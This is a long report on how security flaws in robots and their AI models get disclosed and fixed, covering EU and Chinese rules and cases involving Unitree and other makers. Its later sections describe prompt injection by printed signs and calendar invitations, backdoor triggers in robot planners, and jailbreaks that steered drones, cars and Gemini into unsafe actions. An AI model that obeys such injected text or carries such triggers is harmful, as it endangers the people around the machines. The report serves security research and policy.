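The maker must report the flaw to the Chinese ministry by day 2. That makes a government the third party to the embargo, though the researcher may believe there are only two. European authorities may not know about the flaw, because nobody has exploited it.

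On day 30, the maker confirms that someone is driving mowers out of gardens in Belgium. It must send an early warning to the European platform by day 31 and a fuller notification by day 33, and it must tell affected owners. If it has no EU headquarters, the location of its EU representative, importer, distributor or users determines which national team receives the report. China's ban on sending unpublished details abroad applies to people who find and collect vulnerabilities. The wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers a maker that found the flaw itself, so a cautious company would want the ministry's agreement before it faces a 24-hour deadline.

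The mower still has no fix on day 90. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't stop the researcher from publishing, but the Chinese rules would. Those rules govern activity in China, so the ministry has little power over a researcher in France, but a colleague in Shanghai who helped could be penalized.

The researcher can reduce the imbalance by telling a European coordinator on the same day as the maker. A separate cybersecurity directive, NIS 2, requires each EU country to designate a CSIRT as coordinator, and the CSIRT must accept anonymous reports. Before publication, someone in China who finds a flaw may report it to the robot's maker but not to a European coordinator, even when the maker is European.

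### Is the model part of the product?

If the model is stored on the robot, the Cyber Resilience Act almost certainly covers it. The maker is responsible for the whole product, and the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness of the product that a cyber threat can exploit. That definition isn't limited to errors in code, so it can include a weakness in the model, even though the Act defines software as computer code and a model file consists mostly of numbers set during training. For AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the Act's preamble also lists adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, among the risks to assess.

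A cloud-hosted model counts as part of the robot if it meets three conditions, which SCHUTZWERK draws from the guidance: the processing happens remotely, the robot couldn't perform one of its functions without it, and the robot's maker developed the software or had it developed under its responsibility. It doesn't matter who owns the servers. For example, if a factory robot sends camera images to its maker's own model, which locates a component and sends back the movements, that model is part of the product even if it runs on rented computers.

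If a robot maker rents access to a general-purpose model that another company offers to many customers, the European Union's regulation probably doesn't treat the model as part of the product. The regulation excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the maker's responsibility. The maker must still assess the risks of relying on the model and protect the robot against them, much as it would for a bought-in component. But the model company doesn't acquire a maker's duties under the regulation just because its model controls somebody's robot. The regulation could therefore treat one robot's model as part of the product and not another's, even if both robots misbehave in the same way.

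A household agent can also fall under the Act even if much of its work happens on a server. A purely remote service is generally outside the Act, but a smart speaker is a product, and an agent that the speaker's maker developed to run it can be covered as remote processing. The Act also lists general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes among the "important products" that need stricter checks.

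Specialists don't fully agree on whether update servers count as part of the product. Orrick says the guidance excludes systems that distribute security updates, while SCHUTZWERK includes a maker's own update service. The guidance isn't binding, so a court could decide differently.

### Vehicles, medical devices and other machines

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes motor vehicles covered by the EU's general vehicle-safety regulation, which has its own security requirements. The Act therefore doesn't cover a robotaxi approved as a car, but it normally covers a small delivery robot that travels on the pavement. It also excludes certified aircraft equipment, but most small consumer drones aren't certified. The UK's consumer regime excludes medical devices and, since 2025, most motor vehicles.

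The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also excludes medical devices, and whether a product counts as one depends on the purpose its maker states. A powered exoskeleton sold for treating patients is a medical device, but the Act applies if the company sells much the same machine to hikers.

From 20 January 2027, robots will also have to meet the EU's new Machinery Regulation. Their control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard. An independent body must check certain safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. The regulation doesn't require makers to have a vulnerability disclosure policy.

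The AI Act adds a duty to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious injury caused by a high-risk AI system. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, or 10 days for a death. AI in a machine is usually high-risk if it performs a safety function and the machine needs an independent assessment, so an ordinary mower's navigation model may not qualify. According to a LexBlog summary of Commission guidelines, AI can be high-risk whether a company builds it into the product or supplies it separately through an update or a remote service.

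As adopted in 2024, the AI Act would have applied these rules to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as August 2028. Under either timetable, robot makers don't yet have this reporting duty for such systems.

The two reporting duties have different triggers. If a high-risk model causes a machine to hit someone and no attacker is involved, only the AI Act's duty is likely to apply. If an attacker takes control of the machine but nobody is hurt, the Cyber Resilience Act's duty applies. An attack that injures someone could require reports under both laws, on different timetables. Orrick notes that the Commission has left the overlap between the two laws to possible future guidance.

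### AgiBot's disclosure policy

AgiBot, a Shanghai company that makes humanoid and industrial robots, published its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026) on 4 September 2026, a week before EU reporting began. The policy explicitly covers AI models, as well as control algorithms, safety modules, phone apps and cloud systems. The company aims to acknowledge a report within five business days and finish an initial assessment within ten. Where feasible, it aims to provide a fix or mitigation within 90 days, the window many finders have customarily used.

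This goes further than the UK rules and EN 303 645 by setting a target for repairs, and it comes more than a year before the EU will require a disclosure policy. It is less precise about progress reports, which finders will receive "at reasonable intervals". The UK rules require a maker of consumer products to state when finders will receive these reports, so a regulator might reasonably ask for something more definite.

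AgiBot includes AI models in its scope, so a finder who has made a robot obey a printed sign can report it, though that doesn't settle how AgiBot will handle the report. AgiBot's examples of vulnerability types are all ordinary software errors, and it excludes reports with "no demonstrable security impact". The finder would therefore do well to show what an attacker could make the robot do, not just that the model misread a sign. AgiBot also excludes third-party services that it doesn't operate, which could rule out a model that it rents from another company.

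The publication terms are unclear because the policy contains two versions. In one, AgiBot and the finder must agree on any publication, while in the other AgiBot will coordinate the timing "where feasible". In both, AgiBot asks the finder to allow a reasonable period for repair but doesn't explain what happens if 90 days pass without a fix or an agreement. Finders who follow a patch-or-publish rule should settle this in writing when they send the report.

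People who report a flaw to AgiBot should expect the Chinese government to learn of it. AgiBot promises confidentiality but reserves the right to use reports for "legally required activities", which appear to include notifying the ministry within two days. The policy also provides for advisories, CVE identifiers and entries in the EU's vulnerability database after a fix, so AgiBot expects to have obligations in both China and the EU.

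### Has AI already made the Act obsolete?

The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to assess risks, handle flaws properly and sell only products with no known exploitable vulnerabilities, though it doesn't require products to be perfect. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, July 2026) argues that AI has undermined the assumptions behind the Act. The paper accepts that makers can cope with a flood of new reports by repairing the most important flaws first. The more serious objection is that an AI agent could find a new flaw the week after a robot passes its assessment, making the robot unsafe although nothing in it has changed.

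The main evidence is a dataset of 3,549 exploited vulnerabilities, in which the median time from disclosure to the first known exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. If attackers move that quickly, a maker can't rely on scheduled updates, and its report to the authorities may arrive after the damage is done.

The paper lists several limits of these figures. The figures cover only flaws that someone exploited, about 1% of the total. Because dates are recorded to the nearest day, a gap of several hours can appear as zero. Most of the fall came before capable AI agents existed, so the data can't show that AI caused it. A check against the EU's database gave a similar trend, but 99.8% of those records also appear in the American catalogue, so it offers little independent confirmation. The figures also aren't specific to robots, whose attackers may need to own the machine or stand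 near it.

The argument about certificates is weaker than the argument about speed, because a maker normally assesses conformity before sale but still has duties afterward. Orrick describes a duty to keep testing throughout the support period and to review whether new threats require different tests. A maker that ignored better AI attack tools for five years would be failing that duty. However, the Act has no rule that reopens the formal assessment when attackers improve. This gap is more serious for robots than for web services because robots are updated more slowly.

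Mayoral-Vilches also predicts that automated attacks will become so constant that "active exploitation" stops being a useful trigger for reports. That could happen, but the reporting system is less than three months old and the paper has no data from it. Constant probing doesn't count as exploitation, and makers need to report only when they are reasonably certain that an attack has used a flaw in their product.

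The proposed remedy is to protect each product continuously with an AI defender. In controlled tests, such a defender cut the share of attack goals achieved from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic mower. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells the defender tested. The results support further trials of AI defence, but they are not enough to justify requiring it by law, especially since the defender is itself software that an attacker could target, as the paper acknowledges.

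### What protects finders from legal action?

A finder can break the law by entering a computer without permission, even to help its owner. The most direct protection is a safe harbour, a maker's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules. AgiBot promises to treat good-faith research under its policy as authorised and not to "pursue or support legal action". Under that policy, finders must avoid disrupting services, access as little data as possible and give the company reasonable time before publishing.

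Finders may also interact only with systems they own or have explicit permission to test. This rule is easy to apply to someone who buys a robot and takes it apart. It is much less clear how it applies to the cloud, which the policy lists as in scope even though AgiBot owns it and it serves other customers' robots. A finder who discovers a shared password and uses it to look at a stranger's robot has probably gone outside the safe harbour. Staying within the finder's own account is safer, but it may leave the maker less convinced that the whole fleet is at risk.

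A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors, its cloud supplier or the owners of other robots. The Cyber Resilience Act gives finders no general immunity, and their legal protection varies between EU countries. Belgium protects finders who test systems without permission if they meet strict conditions, including prompt reports to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They also need the centre's consent before publishing, so a Belgian finder who publishes at day 90 without that consent risks losing the protection. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 as enacted contains no public-interest defence for security research.

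Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer-crime law. This policy doesn't prevent state prosecutions or private lawsuits. An exemption from copyright law lets researchers bypass software locks on devices they have lawfully acquired, but it doesn't excuse breaking other laws.

Publishing a flaw can lead to legal trouble even when the testing was lawful. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded an English court to stop academics from publishing details of a flaw in a car immobiliser. Their paper appeared only in 2015, with one sentence removed. A finder who wants to publish by a fixed date therefore needs to check the laws on both publication and access, in their own country and in any country where a co-author works.

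## What happened when researchers reported flaws in robots?

Robot makers have responded to reports in different ways. Some fixed the flaw within a few months and paid the finder. One told the finders that a fix might take years, and another declined to accept reports. When makers fixed flaws on their own servers, owners were protected without having to do anything. Several firmware flaws were still unfixed when the details became public.

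The most detailed accounts are about Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, China, that makes four-legged and humanoid robots. Researchers reported serious flaws to the company three times between May 2025 and the summer of 2026, and it handled the second and third reports much better than the first.

### UniPwn: 129 days and no fix

In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov found that a stranger within Bluetooth range could take complete control of four Unitree models: the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. They called the attack UniPwn. The weakness was in the service that connects a new robot to its owner's Wi-Fi. All the robots used the same built-in encryption keys, so anyone who extracted them from one robot could pose as the owner of another. The service also did not check the data it received. A hijacked robot could attack others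 nearby in the same way, so the flaw was "wormable", meaning that it could spread between robots without human help.

The researchers who found the flaws first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025, according to the timeline in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from AHA!, a group of security researchers that published one of the flaws. Those reporting the flaws had trouble finding the right person. They tried LinkedIn, the code-sharing site GitHub and numerous email addresses, among other channels, according to the security news site BeyondMachines. On 20 July, 67 days after first contact, Unitree said a fix might take years.

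IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that Unitree stopped answering that month. Makris posted the encryption keys on X. On 20 September, day 129, the researchers published the full details and a demonstration attack that restarted the robot.

Unitree therefore had 129 days, nine more than the Zero Day Initiative's 120, the longest of the usual fixed windows. But the embargo was weaker than its length suggests, because Makris's post in July had already revealed part of the attack. The CVE identifiers arrived on 26 September, six days after publication, and scanning tools that rely on them could not look up the flaws during those six days.

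On 29 September, Unitree announced on LinkedIn that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. On 7 October, day 146, AHA! recorded that recent updates did not fix the flaw described in its advisory.

Owners had few ways to protect themselves in the meantime. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics, who took no part in publishing UniPwn, advised them to turn off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network. But he also told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Before publication, Makris had tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, but got no answer. Finders have no list of a maker's customers, so they can privately warn only the few owners they happen to know about.

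### A reply within a day

Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai Peng received a Go2 on 24 October 2025, about a month after UniPwn became public. Within two days they found that someone on the robot's network could run code on it without logging in. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, gives a detailed chronology of what followed:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 (29 October 2025) | The finders ask Unitree how to submit a report |
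| 1 | Unitree replies and asks them to test newer firmware; the first attack fails there, but they discover a second |
| 5 | They send Unitree evidence of the second flaw |
| 8 | A link to their private report appears on X |
| 12 | Unitree reproduces the first flaw |
| 20 | Unitree reproduces the second flaw |
| 21 | Unitree opens a public reporting programme |
| 62 | The finders send a 60-day disclosure notice |
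| 114 | VulnCheck reserves two CVE identifiers |
| 118 | Unitree sends out repaired firmware |
| 121 | The finders publish |

On day 8, a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory broke the embargo by posting the web address of the report, which the finders had given only to Unitree. The researcher took the post down when asked, and Laflamme believes it was an honest mistake. Laflamme doesn't explain how the link left the company. Anyone who saved a copy of the report had it 110 days before the repaired firmware came out.

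Laflamme said Unitree's staff "always responded promptly", but thought the company needed more people working on security. A 90-day window would have ended 28 days before the firmware was ready. Under the 30-day window that Google and Anthropic are moving towards, the details would have come out 88 days before it. This is only one case, and a stricter deadline might have made Unitree work faster. But the case suggests that a robot maker can answer within a day, confirm both flaws within three weeks and still need about four months to deliver a fix.

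The finders also had trouble getting two CVE identifiers. They first tried to reserve them through one numbering authority on 5 January, but still had none when they turned to another, VulnCheck, on 20 February. VulnCheck reserved both within hours.

Laflamme expects the first flaw to remain in the education version of the Go2 despite the repair, because of "the nature and requirements of that offering". When Unitree told the finders in December that it had sent out one of the fixes, they had already stopped checking the company's work and didn't retest it.

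### UniBLEed: the cloud first, then the firmware

Laflamme then spent about three months on Unitree's G1 humanoid, which costs about $20,000 and weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). The resulting attack, UniBLEed, also started over Bluetooth and gave the attacker full control of the robot.

This attack depended partly on Unitree's cloud. Any nearby device could request an encrypted copy of the secret key from a G1. Only Unitree could decrypt the key, but its server would do so for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. The attacker could then exploit a memory error in the robot's own software.

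Unitree fixed the flaw on its server about two months after the report (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). Laflamme had discovered the flaw in May 2026 and says Unitree fixed it between 1 July and 6 August. On 6 August, Unitree paid a $5,000 bounty, with $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for a separate attack through the robot's chatbot service. Laflamme published the details on 27 August.

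After the server repair, the published demonstration no longer worked as described. But The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) points out that the route remained open to someone whose account was linked to the robot, or who had already obtained its key. An attacker who collected a key in June could still use it after the repair.

The memory error was in the firmware, and when Laflamme published, no one had confirmed which version, if any, fixed it. Unitree released new firmware five days later, on 1 September. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), the new firmware reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not tested it. The same source reports total bounties of $6,700 for the work.

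Publishing five days later would have let owners install the update as soon as they read the details. That might have helped a careful laboratory, but many robots would still have been running the old firmware. Unitree had already repaired the server, so a stranger could not use the published method on a robot whose key was still secret.

### What changed at Unitree?

The clearest change is that Unitree now has a public programme for reporting flaws, which opened on 19 November 2025 and has its own website. Earlier that year, researchers had to try one address after another. By August 2026, Unitree was paying for reports.

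Laflamme thinks the company was trying to regain researchers' trust after UniPwn. If so, the case supports the Zero Day Initiative's view that disclosure makes companies act, because Unitree opened the programme two months after the researchers published their findings. But Unitree was also planning to sell shares on the Shanghai stock exchange at a valuation of about $7 billion, which gave it another reason to avoid more bad publicity. This case alone doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

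Part of the improvement may also come from differences between the flaws. The UniPwn keys were built into every robot, so removing them required new firmware. UniBLEed relied on a server that Unitree could change by itself. So the faster repair in 2026 is weaker evidence than the prompt replies that Unitree's attitude had improved.

The researchers' earlier dealings with Unitree also mattered. Makris had previously found a backdoor (a hidden way in) in the company's Go1 robot dog and described "bad experiences" communicating with the company. Laflamme's account of the Go2 report is much more positive. Both accounts give only the researchers' side, and Unitree has published no comparable chronology.

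Robot makers outside China have also been slow to repair flaws. In March 2017 IOActive published an overview of flaws in several companies' robots but withheld the attack techniques to give the makers time to repair the flaws. Five months later SoftBank, the Japanese company behind the Pepper and NAO robots, had not released any patches, though it had told IOActive that it planned to (Fortune, 2017).

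Unitree's replies to researchers have improved more clearly than its products. In February 2026, a weakness in the encryption of its firmware updates appeared to affect its entire current range, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026). On 24 October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another critical flaw in the Go2, with no known attacks. The flaw is a command injection, an error that lets an attacker insert commands into data the robot should treat as harmless. UniPwn used the same kind of error.

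### Vacuum cleaners and a military robot dog

A researcher who uses the name tokay0 found a flaw in Shark's connected robot vacuums. Fixing it required no repair in the home. Each vacuum carried a digital certificate that identified it to its cloud service, but the certificate gave it far too many permissions. An attacker who took the certificate from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same cloud region. On some models, the attacker could access the live camera, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

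The researcher tested the attack on two vacuums bought for the purpose, then watched traffic in one region for 24 hours to estimate how many others might be at risk. More than 1.5 million serial numbers appeared, and about 674,000 of those devices sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature. Modern Robotics & A.I. stresses that these machines had only been visible on the network, not hacked. Many makers' safe-harbour rules forbid taking over a stranger's vacuum, and this method produced evidence about the whole fleet without doing so.

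SharkNinja, the maker, says it "completely addressed" the problem. The researcher says the company fixed it on 20 July 2026. Owners didn't have to install anything because the company changed permissions in its cloud.

A flaw in DJI's Romo robot vacuum exposed live camera pictures, microphone sound and maps of homes from thousands of machines. The company had sent out automatic patches by 18 February 2026, according to Tatar (2026) in *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access*.

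At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke showed that someone could hijack Ecovacs home robots over Bluetooth and switch on their cameras and microphones. An official record of one flaw in the company's phone app followed on 23 January 2025, according to *CVE-2024-52329* (2025), an entry in the European vulnerability database GCVE. The same database has a broader advisory for Ecovacs mowers and vacuums, with instructions for owners to update both the robot's firmware and the app. The repaired firmware version differs by model, so owners have to check which version their robot needs.

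Ghost Robotics makes the Vision 60, a four-legged robot for armed forces and security teams. Three Spanish researchers found that someone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without logging in, watch its cameras and steer it. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reserved an identifier for this second flaw on 23 June 2026 and published it on 27 July, 34 days later. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) lists no solution and no date for the first contact with Ghost Robotics, so the company may have had much longer than 34 days before publication. Modern Robotics & A.I. still listed the flaws as unrepaired on 4 December. Ghost Robotics could have repaired them without telling INCIBE, but the official record lists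 no repaired version for buyers to install.

### Thirty-eight flaws and one refusal

In the March 2026 study of a robot mower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested how makers respond when AI finds the flaws. For each robot, the AI tool worked without technical documents. It searched for network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, built working attacks. The researchers judged what each attack could do in practice.

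The human supervisors stepped in for safety reasons when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud servers. The paper describes the discoveries as autonomous in some places and as supported by the tool in others, so "AI-assisted" is the safer description.

The team found 9 flaws in the mower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. It rated 30 of the 38 as high or critical using a standard scoring system, but no one outside the team checked the ratings. The team found two of the exoskeleton flaws by reading the app's code and did not confirm them with a working attack. It saw one fault in the window cleaner's cloud platform only once and could not reproduce it.

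A separate human team tested the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours, which suggests the robot was easy to break into even without AI. The study is better evidence that consumer robots lack basic protections than that AI can find subtle flaws in well-defended robots. It covered only three robots, and the researchers warn that these can't represent the whole market.

The researchers tried to contact all three makers before publication. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". The paper does not mention a fix from any of the three.

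Hypershell will find that position hard to maintain under the UK and EU rules on connected devices if it sells the exoskeleton to consumers in Europe.

The team is withholding specific attack details until the makers release patches. This helps more when a flaw is hard to find and exploit. An attacker who learns that a memory error exists still has to find it and work out how to use it, but a warning that a robot obeys any phone that connects reveals most of the attack.

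The team also went further into Hypershell's systems than many safe-harbour rules would allow. It found a password for the company's support mailbox, which held an estimated 3,300 messages, and a script fetched the 20 most recent. This showed how serious the exposure was, but a more cautious researcher would have reported the password without opening any customer's email.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose not to request CVE identifiers for any of the 38 flaws. They argue that the system mainly gives researchers credit and does little to get products fixed. The backlog they describe is real, and an identifier would not have made Hypershell answer. But without identifiers, the flaws will be missing from scanning tools and from counts of robot vulnerabilities based on CVE records.

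### The cases compared

Day numbers in the table below count from the finders' first attempt to contact the maker. Where the published accounts do not date that attempt, the table gives calendar dates.

| Case | First reply | Repair | Publication | Where the maker made the repair | What owners had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn, four Unitree models | By day 67 | None by day 146 | Day 129 | Promised an update | Turn off Bluetooth and isolate the robot |
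| Unitree Go2 | Day 1 | Day 118, except for one flaw in the education version | Day 121 | Firmware | Make sure the robot has the new version |
| UniBLEed, Unitree G1 | Undated | Cloud by 6 August 2026; firmware reportedly on 1 September | 27 August 2026 | Cloud, then firmware | Nothing for the cloud repair; install the firmware |
| Shark vacuums | Undated | 20 July 2026 | By 4 December 2026 | Cloud | Nothing |
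| DJI Romo | Undated | By 18 February 2026 | By 18 February 2026 | Automatic patches | Nothing |
| Ecovacs robots | Undated | Undated | Talk in 2024, first record cited here in January 2025 | Firmware and phone app | Update both |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Undated | None reported | 27 July 2026 | None reported | No update to install |
| Hypershell exoskeleton | Refused, undated | None reported | March 2026 | None reported | No update to install |

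The repair depended heavily on where the flaw was. Shark could protect every vacuum by changing permissions in its cloud, and Unitree could partly protect the G1 the same way. Flaws in software on the robot itself went unfixed the longest. A maker with good control over its cloud can therefore look more responsive than one whose flaw is in a motor controller, even if both work equally hard.

Only two of the eight cases, both involving Unitree, have a public record complete enough to count the days from first contact to publication. Two cases are too few to calculate a typical repair time for robots. If makers' advisories gave the dates of both the first report and the patch, outsiders could compare companies' repair times without relying on researchers' blogs.

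### How many robot flaws get fixed?

The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to DEF CON, released a larger set of records on 2 December 2026, when it opened a database of publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and related AI software. Its first analysis uses data up to 16 November. Of the 255 records specific to robots, 127 (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

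The analysis also found that 167 of the robot records (65.5%) described flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network, without a login or any action by the user. The group judged that 81 of the records (31.8%) described flaws that could seriously affect physical safety, but this does not mean that attackers have hurt anyone.

Makers may have fixed more than 49.8% of the robot flaws. The other 128 records lack confirmed evidence of a fix, but some makers repair flaws without saying so, and some reported repairs have not been checked. Unitree reportedly released a repair for the G1 in its September firmware, for example, but the finder has not checked it. To reach the 90% figure for AI software, makers would have to have repaired about 103 of those 128 flaws, or four in five, without leaving confirmed evidence. That seems unlikely, so robots probably do lag behind AI software, though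 perhaps by less than the gap between 49.8% and 90%.

Part of the gap may exist because outsiders can see fixes to AI software more easily than fixes to robots. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can look up the change that fixed a flaw. Robot firmware is usually private, and a manufacturer that fixes a flaw on its own server may never publish a notice.

The choice of robots to test also affects the figures. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. Expensive factory and hospital machines may have received less attention, so a low number of records for one of them is weak evidence that it is secure. A single test can also produce many records for one product, such as the 17 flaws in the window cleaner. If the maker doesn't respond, those records can lower the average for the whole field.

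The same few people appear repeatedly in the public record. Laflamme and Peng, who reported the Go2 flaws, co-wrote the study of the three consumer robots. Lucas Apa of IOActive, who worked on the 2017 tests, also co-wrote it. Mayoral-Vilches, the study's lead author, has written about humanoid robots with Makris and Finisterre. Which robots these researchers choose to test, and how willing they are to publish when a maker is slow, can noticeably change the contents of a database of 255 records.

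The security firm VicOne, which benefits when robots look insecure, helped build the database. Its researchers also organise the related Robotic Hacking Village, according to the village's listing on CTFtime, a site for hacking competitions. Others can check the counts because the database is open, but the judgement about physical safety deserves more caution.

The record can also look better than reality because the database includes only flaws that someone has disclosed. It omits a flaw if the maker and finder agree to permanent silence, or if the finder gives up after receiving no reply. Such flaws are probably less likely than others to have a fix.

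### Almost all the flaws were outside the model

The flaws in these robots were shared keys, missing logins, excessive permissions and unchecked data. An attacker could exploit any of them without a trained model making a mistake. A researcher could describe each flaw to an engineer, who could change the code or the settings and test whether the attack still worked.

The G1's chatbot service had a file-upload flaw that could also occur in software without a chatbot. The service accepts files that add to what the chatbot knows, but it didn't properly check where it saved them. An attacker could therefore place a file where another part of the robot would run it as a program. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* classifies the causes as a missing login check and a failure to restrict where files go.

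Ordinary flaws can still affect the model. Laflamme warns that someone with full control of a G1 could replace its onboard image-recognition models, interfere with how it perceives and moves, or disable collision detection. The robot would then behave as if its AI had failed, and an investigator who examined only the model's behaviour could miss the Bluetooth flaw that let the attacker in.

The small number of model flaws in these reports doesn't show that the models are secure. A researcher who can take over a robot through its Wi-Fi setup has little need to trick its model, and ordinary software errors fit existing reporting forms and CVE categories. There is at least one exception. Calendify's *Skynet Starter Kit*, the abstract of a conference talk on Unitree's robots, describes using prompt injection against a robot's AI agent to gain full control of the robot's computer.

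## Does a way of tricking the AI model count as a vulnerability?

A way of tricking the model can count as a vulnerability. The CVE programme's definition covers behaviour as well as code, so the answer depends mainly on whether an attacker can use the trick to break a security policy. But makers have little experience with reports about the model itself. Specialists disagree about whether a model should ever receive a CVE identifier, and some bounty programmes have excluded this kind of report. Researchers have made such tricks work on a small robot car and a commercial home assistant.

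### Signs, invitations and hidden triggers

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, put readable signs in front of machines controlled by either OpenAI's GPT-4o or the open-weight InternVL, both general-purpose models. The attacker in these tests could not touch the machine or its software but could try out signs on the same model beforehand.

The team used more than 100 images for three tasks. Two tasks used simulated images, and a drone had to choose a roof for an emergency landing in one and find a police car in the other. In the third, the model had to decide what a car should do, based on photographs of real streets with the sign added digitally. The researchers then printed signs and tested them on a small robot car with another vehicle blocking its path. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. For the first three tasks, it covers only images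 that the team had not used to design the sign.

| Task | Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof | Simulation | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone finding a police car | Simulation | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Car in a street | Edited photographs | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | Real | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
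| Robot car, sign to one side | Real | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

InternVL chose the attacker's action in a third of the street scenes without a sign, so adding one raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but was easier to hijack, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading ability. In one test, GPT-4o wrote that driving forward could cause a collision, then directed the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

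These percentages are rates of wrong commands, not crashes. In a separate flight simulation, the sign diverted the drone to the dangerous roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, it always landed on the safe one. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, so the rates may differ for current ones. The team released its code, and the paper doesn't mention warning the developers of either model.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistant, which people were already using at home. The researchers hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the recipient asked Gemini about upcoming meetings, it read the title and later opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. The researchers filmed the attacks working on their own accounts, but the films don't show how often the attacks succeed.

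The researchers told Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days. It then added several defences, including confirmation steps for sensitive actions and software that looks for injected instructions. In a statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the attacks had opened physical windows.

An attacker can also tamper with a model before it reaches the robot. *MuTRAP* (2025) describes a way to hide several triggers in a model that plans a robot's tasks. This kind of attack creates a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. The researchers tested the method on several models, demonstrated it on a real robot, and warn that the threat "can be fatal". Researchers who plant a trigger in their own copy of a model haven't found a flaw in anyone's product, so they have no particular maker to warn.

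This research is recent. Liu and colleagues recount that RoboPAIR, from 2024, automated the search for wording that makes a robot behave unsafely. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studied prompt injection in systems with several AI agents. It fed the hostile text straight to the model instead of having a camera read it, so its success rates are an upper limit for attacks that use a real sign.

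### What if models had CVE identifiers?

In 2020, Spring and colleagues imagined giving CVE identifiers to learning algorithms and to trained models, and followed each case from discovery to repair.

Their example for algorithms was a real CERT/CC notice that had no CVE identifier. It warned that attackers can cause arbitrary mistakes in classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard way of training neural networks. Giving the notice an identifier would change little about discovery, except that the researchers behind more than 1,900 academic papers would count as vulnerability finders.

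The later stages would be harder. Nobody owns gradient descent, and there is no list of the products that depend on it, so a coordinator wouldn't know whom to tell. Academic researchers in this field also tend to publish without warning anyone, which conflicts with coordinated disclosure. Scanning tools usually can't identify which algorithm a product uses, and an administrator who found an affected system would have no patch to install.

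Spring and colleagues concluded that the notice qualified for an identifier under the CVE rules of the time. Several of CERT/CC's own analysts still preferred to record it as a general category of weakness. One reason was that many organisations must promptly fix every flaw that has an identifier, and nobody knew how to fix this one.

A trained model is easier to treat as a product, because it has a version and people can download it. The example here was a T-shirt with a pattern that hides its wearer from two popular image-recognition models. A notice about those models could include useful advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, because it is harder to make a pattern that fools those cameras. There may be a precedent in Face ID, Apple's face-recognition lock. Apple received an identifier for a flaw in Face ID and said it had fixed the flaw by improving the models.

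The drawback was that, as of 2020, any trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every new model would come with at least one open identifier. Spring and colleagues thought this could usefully warn buyers but might also discourage researchers from sharing models, and they made no firm recommendation for or against the idea. They expected no more than several hundred such identifiers a year, compared with about 20,000 for all products in 2019. That estimate now looks low because AI tools have multiplied the number of reports.

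### A separate process for flaws

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a new process to run alongside the CVE system. It defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. This is broader than a vulnerability because it doesn't require an attacker or a breach of security policy.

Their main argument is that everyone expects models to make mistakes. A report that one unwanted email got past a spam filter is almost useless to the filter's maker, while a report of an easy way to get any email past it is valuable. Makers therefore need evidence of a pattern and an agreed statement of what the model is supposed to do.

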